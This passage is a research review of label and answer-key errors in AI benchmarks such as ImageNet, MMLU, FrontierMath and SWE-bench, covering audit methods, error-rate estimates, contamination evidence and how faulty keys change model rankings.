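Hossain and colleagues found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, so even twelve of them can agree on a wrong answer. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used three fairly small models to audit MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both disagreed with the answer key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases. The researchers estimated how often this would happen by chance by shuffling the answers between questions, and got 26% to 27%.

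The gap may exist because the models share misconceptions or because the key is wrong, in which case two models that are both right will agree. The answers alone can't show which explanation is correct. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions on which every readable answer was the same option but the key gave a different one. They call these questions candidates rather than errors, and no one has relabeled them. The rate, 8.9%, is similar to the error rate that other researchers found in MMStar by collecting new human labels, but the two groups may not have flagged the same questions.

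Shared errors are easier to see where the answer key is probably right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looks at six science problems on which four models agreed with one another but not with the key. On two of them, the models were right but wrote the answer in a different format. On the other four, they shared a habit or an assumption. For example, all four models gave an energy as 1900 kJ per mole, while the key gave it as 11.44 kJ per gram. On another problem, all four named the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

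Using models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

Agreement among models' answers is less reliable when the questions are harder for them. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each of many medical questions. Unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, which is meant for specialists. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong because the answer key was faulty. Showing the models retrieved evidence against their answers helped to distinguish wrong unanimous answers from right ones, because the models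 abandoned 14% to 27% of the wrong ones but only 3% to 6% of the right ones. Telling them to play devil's advocate without such evidence changed nothing.

Yue and Vance's 91% therefore measures current models on questions that are mostly easy for them. It would be risky to expect the same result on a benchmark at the edge of what models can do, where auditors would most like help.

### From flags to an error rate

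A sound audit starts by using more than one method to flag examples that may be mislabeled, because different methods catch different errors. Truong and colleagues found that even their three related statistics flagged different sets of questions. The auditor then mixes the flagged examples with a random sample of unflagged ones, so that reviewers can't tell which were flagged.

The reviewers should choose their own answer before they see the key, and should not see the suspected correction at all. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with crowdworkers showed that a suggestion can strongly influence people's answers. In the ImageNet part of the 2021 study of test sets, reviewers saw both the given label and the proposed one. Crowdworkers chose the proposed label for about 25% of flagged images, and experts chose it for about 18% of the same images. For one picture labeled "tick", the crowdworkers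 accepted the proposed correction, "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither. The suggestion was not the only reason for the difference between the groups, because the experts also spent 67 seconds on each image while the crowdworkers spent five.

*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes a similar audit of 445 questions that divided the four leading models, 107 that all twelve models missed and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved. The auditor, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, saw none of the models' answers and did not know which group a question came from. It chose its own answer before rating the answer key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, rejected 11 of the 136 objections. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight models agreed on another answer. The objection to the key survived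 for 59 of those 94 (63%), well below the 91% in MMLU. Because the auditor is a language model, it may share errors with the models under test, and human reviewers would make the result more convincing.

The last step is to estimate the total number of errors:

total errors = flagged examples × error rate among them + unflagged examples × error rate in the random sample

Confident learning flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. In the 2021 study, experts reviewed 934 flagged images and 1,000 unflagged ones, and rejected the labels of 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. At those rates, there would be about 2,250 errors among all the flagged images (5,440 × 0.414) and 7,130 among the rest (44,560 × 0.16), or about 19% of the whole set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller put the total close to 20%, using the crowdworkers' count for the flagged images. Their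 first estimate, made without the unflagged sample, was 6%.

By the experts' judgments, precision was 41% and recall was about 24% (2,250/9,380), far lower than the recall in the CIFAR-10 test with artificial errors.

With 1,000 unflagged images, the margin of error on the 16% is about 2.3 points, so the total could plausibly be from 17% to 21%. A sample of 60 would be much too small, because even if reviewers found no errors in it, the true error rate among unflagged images could still be nearly 5%.

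Auditors also need to decide in advance what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged images that the experts rejected, the given label was correct but another label also fit. If an image counts as an error only when the experts preferred the proposed label to the given one, the estimated total drops from 19% to about 5%, and recall rises to 40%.

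## How many answers in well-known benchmarks are wrong?

Since 2024, auditors have rechecked several of the benchmarks that AI developers cite most, and have estimated that between about 6% and 42% of the items are faulty. The estimates vary because the benchmarks differ in quality, and because the auditors chose items in different ways and counted different things as faults. A fault can be a wrong answer in the answer key, a question with no clear answer, or a scoring program that rejects a correct response.

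### ImageNet

After relabeling all 50,000 validation images, Volkov and colleagues compared the new labels with the originals.

| Result of relabeling | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, but not the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
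| No object from any ImageNet category | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The original label is wrong for 6,036 images, or about 12%. Multiple valid labels are also a problem, affecting 33.3% of the images. Earlier relabeling projects put that share between 11% and 21.6%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators began by labeling every object they could find. This thoroughness lowers the error rate, because the more objects annotators list for an image, the more likely the original label is to be among them.

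Earlier research on ImageNet's flaws turned out not to be enough for the team to write reliable guidelines in advance, partly because many category names don't match the pictures. The "tiger cat" category contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but most of the photographs show corn. Annotators therefore had to decide what each category meant before they could judge which pictures belonged in it. They studied the category's images, wrote a working definition in a shared table, and took difficult cases to a group chat with the researchers.

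Once labeling began, the researchers periodically gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and the differences between their answers exposed more gaps in the guidelines. Each change to the guidelines left some earlier labels out of date, so the annotators are now going through the images again with the final version. The researchers expect only minor changes. Some labels will remain guesses. For example, the annotators labeled white cream on a person's skin as sunscreen because the person was at a beach, but labeled it as body paint in a similar picture with a festival in the background.

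The new definitions also affect the 12%, because the team preferred to rename a category rather than discard its images. If "ear" is redefined to mean corn, a photograph of corn with that label counts as correct, though it would be an error under WordNet's definition. A stricter auditor could reasonably report a higher rate.

Correcting the labels raised some models' scores much more than others. Excluding images with no valid label, GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, went from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 91.33% to 91.38%. Under the new labels, a model gains credit for valid answers previously marked wrong and loses credit for reproducing the old labels' mistakes. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out for EVA-02, which had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes from the training set. On the 2,763 images given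 a single new label that differed from the original, EVA-02 gave the new label 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%.

### Test sets built from ImageNet

Researchers have built many test sets from ImageNet. Some reuse its images and labels, so they contain the same errors. Others apply its categories to new images. If two categories overlap, as "laptop" and "notebook computer" do, new photographs of laptops will also have arbitrary labels.

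Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of errors in six sets of new images without relabeling them. They chose two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and looked only at images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, that shared answer was wrong according to the new labels 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues collected from Flickr, the shared answer differed from the given label 11.2% of the time. If the models were wrong together equally often on both sets, the remaining 6.4% must be label errors, or 436 of the 6,801 images on which the models agreed.

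The same calculation gives 2,861 errors in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 drawings, and 433 in ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs. Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out images on which the two models disagreed. However, the figures could be too high if the models are wrong together more often on unfamiliar material, especially on ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs that classifiers get wrong. The estimates are a good reason to relabel these sets, but they can't replace relabeling.

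### MMLU

*Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Fourteen experts checked 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, looking up the original sources where they could. They judged first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the answer key gave that option. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions failed. The estimate for the whole benchmark is lower because it weights each subject by its size, and subjects with higher error rates tend to have fewer questions.

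Many of the faults look like copying mistakes. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and part of the question ended up as option A while the real option D was missing. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16" without including it. One formal logic question treats (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing. Law questions often depend on US law without specifying it.

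Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sampled questions. About a third had a wrong answer in the key, often for easy questions, which suggests that something went wrong when the makers extracted the answers from a textbook. The 57% depends somewhat on who did the checking, since three annotators who judged whether virology questions were faulty agreed at a kappa of only 0.67, compared with 1.0 for formal logic.

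Dropping the faulty questions raised GPT-4o's virology score from 60% to 91% and that of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, from 57% to 93%. In professional law, GPT-4o's score fell from 72% to 70%. A few of the reported changes must have some other cause. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%, and dropping questions could have caused that only if the auditors had removed more than 80 of the 100. More likely, something went wrong in running the model or reading its answers.

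The effect is smaller across all 57 subjects taken together. If 6.5% of questions are faulty, a model that answers every sound question correctly and gets no credit on the rest scores 93.5%. The faulty questions hardly mattered when the best models scored 60%, but they make small differences between high-scoring models hard to interpret.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. After outside reviewers reported ambiguous questions and wrong answers, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba checked the whole set for *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts assessed each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the company's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved.

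The audit does not show that 73% of the benchmark is faulty. Many of the 1,143 corrections changed only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring. The unresolved questions are partly due to the audit's limits, because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and usually left doubtful questions in other fields unresolved.

The published scores allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after correction, and separately on the subset in which the question or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 9.95/38.0, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining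 two. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had an error that could affect scores, as did an unknown number of the unresolved questions.

| Model | All text questions: before | After | Changed questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

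After correction, all four models did better on the changed questions than on the whole set. Perhaps the experts could only repair the easier questions. Or the models may have influenced the new answers, since the experts considered model-written proposals along with other evidence. If so, part of the gain reflects agreement between models rather than correctness. Zhai and colleagues had experts make every final decision, which reduces but does not remove this risk.

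Some of the corrections are also open to argument. One question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes each token and a target model accepts or rejects it. The target accepts a token with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models give that token. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the draft and target are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on the chip round numbers slightly differently. The new answer is exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal in theory. The new answer is the natural one for a question about the algorithm, but an engineer testing a real system could defend the old one.

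### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems written by expert mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built it with funding from OpenAI. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the 50 hardest in Tier 4.

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate in FrontierMath were low. According to Epoch AI, mathematicians reviewed a random subsample a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. At the original release, it estimated that 7% of problems were faulty (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It followed this with a human review.

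Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives a final count of 147 problems with errors out of 350, or 42%. Version 2, released on June 12, corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4. It also dropped 5 problems from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, leaving 338. The human review found more faulty problems than the models had flagged by May.

The earlier reviewers checked a random sample, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 5% and 42%. They must have missed most of the errors or used a looser standard. Checking a problem properly can take as long as solving it, and a reviewer who follows the author's solution may repeat the author's mistake.

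Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page, which describes the benchmark's first version, reports an error in the statement of a published sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written and answered 281718171540, but the answer key contained the answer to the problem its author had intended.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that on version 2 the models rank similarly and "scores are higher across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Seeing the effect of the correction, however, requires scores for the same model on both versions. In the table, scores on the original version come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and those on version 2 come from a third-party leaderboard quoted in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied.

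| Model and tier | Original version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% |

For Tiers 1–3, the correction could explain the whole increase. About 43% of the original problems were faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and matched none of the faulty keys would have scored about 57%. GPT-5.5 Pro was already close to that limit, having solved about nine in ten of the sound problems. To reach 87.7%, it needed to solve roughly 80% of the corrected problems, which is plausible given its results on the sound ones.

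The correction can't explain the whole gain in Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private and reports scores on those. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 19 of the 48 private problems in the first version (39.6%) and 32 of the 41 in version 2 (78.0%). Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so solving all of them would have raised the total to 31 at most. OpenAI and the leaderboard may have run the model with different settings, or the model may have had a luckier run. Most of the gain could still come from the correction, but these scores are too imprecise to show exactly how much.

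### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on real reports of bugs and missing features in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and must write a change. The scoring program runs tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests that check whether everything else still works. The model doesn't see the tests, and its change must pass all of them. OpenAI released this set in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to remove faulty ones.

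OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

One of the 82 comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. It includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted to see something like "a : String" in the output.

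The programmer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. The report doesn't mention that name. If a model makes the diagrams show type hints correctly but calls its function `read_type_hint`, the test file fails with an import error before it checks any diagrams, and the model gets no credit for a correct solution.

Of the 138 tasks, 49 (35.5%) had tests that were too strict about details like this. Another 26 (18.8%) had tests for features missing from the task description. In one of these, from the mathematics library SymPy, the programmers had fixed three problems with a function at once. The description mentions only one, but the tests cover all three. Another 7 (5.1%) had other faults.

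The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model, o3, kept failing, and faulty tasks should be much more common among those than in the rest of the benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 82/500, or 16.4%. That is a minimum, since the audit didn't cover the other tasks. Their tests must be possible to pass, because o3 passed them consistently, but they may be too lenient.

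### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. It had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the second, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

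Yet the best models' pass rate on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks and fails 144. Even if all 144 failures were among the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken, the model must have passed the other 105. If 200 tasks were broken, as the agents counted, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

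Some faults make a task easier. OpenAI found tests that check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agents put it at 4.1% (about 30). Both counts are too low to explain all the passes, so the model must also have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. A model can sometimes infer an unstated name from the surrounding code, or it may reproduce the original fix from its training data.

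The 80.3% therefore includes some incomplete solutions and excludes some correct ones. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to tell which effect is larger. Lenient tests may also be more common than either review found, since a wrongly accepted solution produces no error message to alert reviewers.

### Evidence of contamination

The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified also gave OpenAI evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, had tests that used a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from outside the task that helped it pass, namely that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1.

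OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the original fix and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. For the most serious cases, another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models under test reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

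Some of these examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 received part of a description saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and wrote almost exactly the original fix. A good programmer might have done the same, because the fix is a two-line check for a missing username or password. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, which is much harder to explain as a good guess. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and supplied details of the problem and the fix.

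This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also reports that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this adds to a score. OpenAI applied the same method to SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The evidence of memorization is weaker for other benchmarks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports possible signs of it in subjects including professional law, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. But a law question may be classed as faulty just because it doesn't say that US law applies, and a model that assumes US law could answer it correctly without having seen it before.

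FrontierMath raises a different concern because OpenAI, which paid for it, has access to many of the solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out problems, whose solutions it did not have. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Tier 4 has only 20 held-out problems, so the comparison could miss a moderate effect, but it shows no sign of a large one.

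### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The error rate in a random sample estimates the rate for the whole benchmark, but the rate among suspicious items mostly measures how well the auditors chose those items. The 6.5% for MMLU is therefore compatible with Yue and Vance's 91%. The wrong answer keys Yue and Vance found make up only 1.2% of the questions they tested.

| Benchmark | Items checked | Faulty among those checked | Rate for the whole benchmark |
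|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole benchmark** | | | |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | About 26% of text-only questions | Unknown, as 689 questions remain unresolved |
| FrontierMath, 2026 audit | 350 | 42% | 42% |
| **Random sample** | | | |
| MMLU | 5,700 | Over 9% | 6.5% after weighting by subject |
| FrontierMath, early review | A random subsample | About 5% | About 5%, since overtaken by the 2026 audit |
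| **Suspicious items only** | | | |
| MMLU (Yue and Vance) | 69 of 5,406 | At least 91% | At least 1.2% of the 5,406 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | 87% | At least 34.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher | 286 of 731 | 70% | At least 27.4% |

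## Do wrong test answers change which model looks best?

Wrong answers in a test's key change every model's score, but they don't necessarily change the ranking. Whether they do depends on how many answers in the key are wrong and how often each model gives those same wrong answers.

### How wrong keys enter a score

Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key and *a* the share of sound items that a model answers correctly. Let *b* be the share of wrong keys that its answers match. The benchmark then reports

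score = (1 − e)a + eb

Suppose 10% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong. Model A answers 97% of the correctly labeled questions correctly and matches 5% of the wrong answers, so it scores 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.878. Model B answers only 94% of the correctly labeled questions correctly but matches 40% of the wrong answers. It scores 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.886 and ranks first, although it is the worse model.

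If both models matched wrong keys equally often, *eb* would be the same for both and the better model would stay ahead. The gap would only shrink, in this case to 90% of its true size. Subtracting one score from the other gives

observed lead = (1 − e) × (difference in a) + e × (difference in b)

So the leader may be no better than its rival if its *b* exceeds the rival's by at least the observed lead divided by *e*. Model B leads by 0.8 points, so a difference of 8 points in *b* would have been enough. The actual difference is 35 points.

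| Share of wrong keys | Extra *b* needed to explain a 1-point lead |
|---|---|
| 3% | 33 points |
| 6.5% (the estimate for MMLU) | 15 points |
| 12% (ImageNet) | 8 points |
| 42% (FrontierMath's first version) | 2.4 points |

Models can differ widely in *b*, the share of wrong labels they agree with. Land and Bikel tested reward models, which score other models' answers, and found one that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. They consider this consistent with contamination or with too much tuning to the benchmark. At MMLU's error rate, a 40-point difference in *b* would put a model 2.6 points ahead of an equally good model.

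By the same formula, a model that answers every sound item correctly scores 1 − e + eb, which is 90% in the example if it never matches a wrong key. A higher score means that the model matches some wrong keys or that the estimate of *e* is too high.

Wrong test answers also make progress harder to see when models are close to perfect. Suppose 10% of a test's listed answers are wrong, and neither of two models ever gives those wrong answers. If the first model misses 2% of the correctly labeled items and the second misses 1%, the second makes half as many mistakes on those items, but its recorded error rate is 10.9%, against 11.8% for the first.

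### ImageNet models that match the wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets in 2021, then checked whether correcting the wrong labels changed how models ranked. Error rates ranged from 0.15% in MNIST to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles, and averaged at least 3.3%. For ImageNet, the team corrected a label when reviewers agreed on the replacement and dropped the image when reviewers found no single right label. The ranking of 34 models stayed essentially the same.

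The formula predicts this for so few corrections. The relabeled images made up only 2.9% of the corrected set, so a 1-point lead could disappear only if the models' *b* differed by about 34 points. In a later expert review, the team estimated ImageNet's total error rate at near 20%, so most of the wrong labels were still in the "corrected" set.

On the 1,428 relabeled images alone, however, the models' ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, came first of 34 by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

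The team simulated noisier test sets by randomly removing correctly labeled images, to find out how common such images would have to be to change the overall ranking. On corrected labels, ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 once relabeled images made up 9% of the test set, about 6 percentage points more than in the real one. In CIFAR-10, VGG-11 scored higher than the larger VGG-19 after an increase of about 5 points. In both cases, the larger network still scored higher on the original labels, so a developer who had only those labels would have chosen it.

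The larger networks could not have memorized these images, because the images were not in their training data. But ImageNet's makers labeled the training and validation images by the same procedure, so both sets contain the same kinds of mistakes. One confirmed error is a black stork labeled "white stork". If the training set has many black storks with that label, a large network may learn to label them the same way and be marked correct when the test set repeats the mistake. A small network is less able to learn such detailed patterns.

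Northcutt and colleagues suggest a second cause. For years, researchers kept the network designs that scored best on the original labels, and some of those designs may have scored well because they reproduced labeling mistakes. The study could not separate the two explanations.

Part of the reversal may also come from how the team chose the images. They used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels, and included an image in the relabeled group only if reviewers preferred the network's suggested label. Networks similar to ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels, as did ResNet-50 itself, which rose from 20th to 2nd.

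The complete relabeling by Volkov and colleagues avoids this problem. EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet's labels, led GPT-5.4 by 18.8 points under the original labels and by 13.8 under the new ones.

### Benchmarks built from failures

When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. This also selects mislabeled items, because a model that correctly identifies a mislabeled picture is marked wrong. To measure this effect, Guo applied such filters to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and used the new labels from Volkov and colleagues to find which original labels were wrong.

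Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of all images that survive the filter, and *c* the share of mislabeled images that survive it. Out of *N* images, πN are mislabeled and πcN of those survive, while the total number of survivors is fN. The share of survivors with wrong labels is therefore

θ = πcN / fN = πc / f

The filter raises the error rate whenever *c* is larger than *f*, meaning that mislabeled images survive more often than images in general.

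In Guo's strictest test, all 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 of the 50,000 images, so *f* is 3.8%. Of those images with a clear new label, 61% had been mislabeled, compared with 11.1% overall. (The overall figure is slightly below Volkov and colleagues' 12% because Guo leaves out uncertain images and accepts duplicate category names.) Solving for *c* gives 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, or about 21%. By the same reasoning, all the classifiers failed on only about 1.7% of correctly labeled images, so they were about 12 times as likely to all fail on a mislabeled image.

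| Images kept | Share kept | Mislabeled among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | About 25% | 28% |
| Four models are wrong (the rule used for ImageNet-D) | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 classifiers are wrong | 3.8% | 61% |
| One model is wrong on all 324 zoomed crops (the rule used for ImageNet-Hard) | 3.3% | 53.6% |

Of the images on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard example a benchmark maker would look for. Most of the other correctly labeled images in this group showed several objects.

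As filters add more models or more views of each image, the share of surviving images that are mislabeled rises by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 each time the number of surviving images halves. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern using one family of models, and it predicted the error rates for two other families to within 2.4 percentage points on average. The curve did worse on new images. For the strictest filter on ImageNetV2, it predicted that 46% of the surviving images would be mislabeled, but 67% were.

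ImageNet-A is an exception. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and it covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet's own images, 24% of the images kept were mislabeled, although the curve predicted 60%. The shorter list of possible answers appears to explain the difference. When the network could choose from all 1,000 categories, 28% of the images kept were mislabeled, within 4 points of the curve's prediction for that filter. With only 200 categories, the filter kept fewer images but was no better at picking out wrong labels.

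About 10% of the labels in the published version of ImageNet-A are wrong, no more than in ImageNet. That estimate comes from one annotator, who could not decide on 60 of 200 images, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. After the filtering, people also selected clear pictures of single objects, which probably reduced the errors. By contrast, about 32% of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct label.

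These errors affected scores more than rankings. Guo rescored models on the part of ImageNet-Hard that came from ImageNet. Accepting the new labels alongside the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Counting only the new labels, on images that had a valid one, raised it from 64.3% to 65.3%. The second increase was small because the model gained credit for 26% of its recorded errors but lost credit for 13% of its recorded successes, where it had matched a wrong label.

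Guo compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 minus twice the share of model pairs that swap order. Under the strict rule, τ was 0.93, so about 3.5% of pairs swapped, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. This suggests that the broad order is stable, but a move of two places can change which model comes first.

Some of these images were hard for reasons other than wrong labels. On images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy. They averaged 44% on the 444 of those images whose labels were confirmed by both of ImageNet's major relabeling projects. Benchmark makers can therefore remove the errors and still have a difficult test, as long as they check the images they keep. Benchmarks that don't use images need this check too, since Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam among those built from model failures.

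### Rankings that survive correction

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* also found a stable ranking. Its automated reviewer flagged 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed and 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing these 125 questions from the full set of 3,076 left the twelve models in the same order.

The 65 missed questions that failed the audit could not have changed the models' order because no model had scored on them. They only lowered the highest achievable score. The researchers put that score about 3.5 points below 100% because of all 107 missed questions, but 42 of those passed the audit, and a better model might answer them. The other 60 questions could have changed the order, but they make up only 2% of the total. The four leading models' confidence intervals also overlap on every benchmark, so their order was uncertain even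 before the audit.

*KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of how well image generators use knowledge of the world, found a similar result after correcting an automatic grader's mistakes by hand. Among the five models checked, the leader stayed first and only two adjacent models swapped places (Kendall's τ = 0.80).

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity across countries, ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed some of the grader's verdicts. The rankings hardly changed. Their average Spearman's rank correlation with the original order was between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This is expected, because random mistakes affect all models in much the same way. The researchers acknowledge that the result does not rule out systematic mistakes that favor some models.

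### The BIRD leaderboard

Correcting errors in a sample of the BIRD benchmark drastically changed the ranking of systems. BIRD tests systems that turn questions about a database into SQL queries. A system gets credit if its query returns the same result as the answer key's query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took a random 100 of the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set, found that 48 needed correcting, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample.

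| System | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

After the corrections, systems moved five places on average, and Spearman's correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. In five of the items where correcting the key alone gave CHESS credit, the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates from the count, so the scoring program had marked CHESS's answer wrong. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake on two of those items. It lost credit for them after the correction, and its score fell from 56% to 52%.

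With only 100 items, a score of 62% has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so closely matched systems can easily swap places by chance. The sample does seem fairly typical, because the ranking on its uncorrected version had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but that doesn't show that the corrected ranking would hold on other items.

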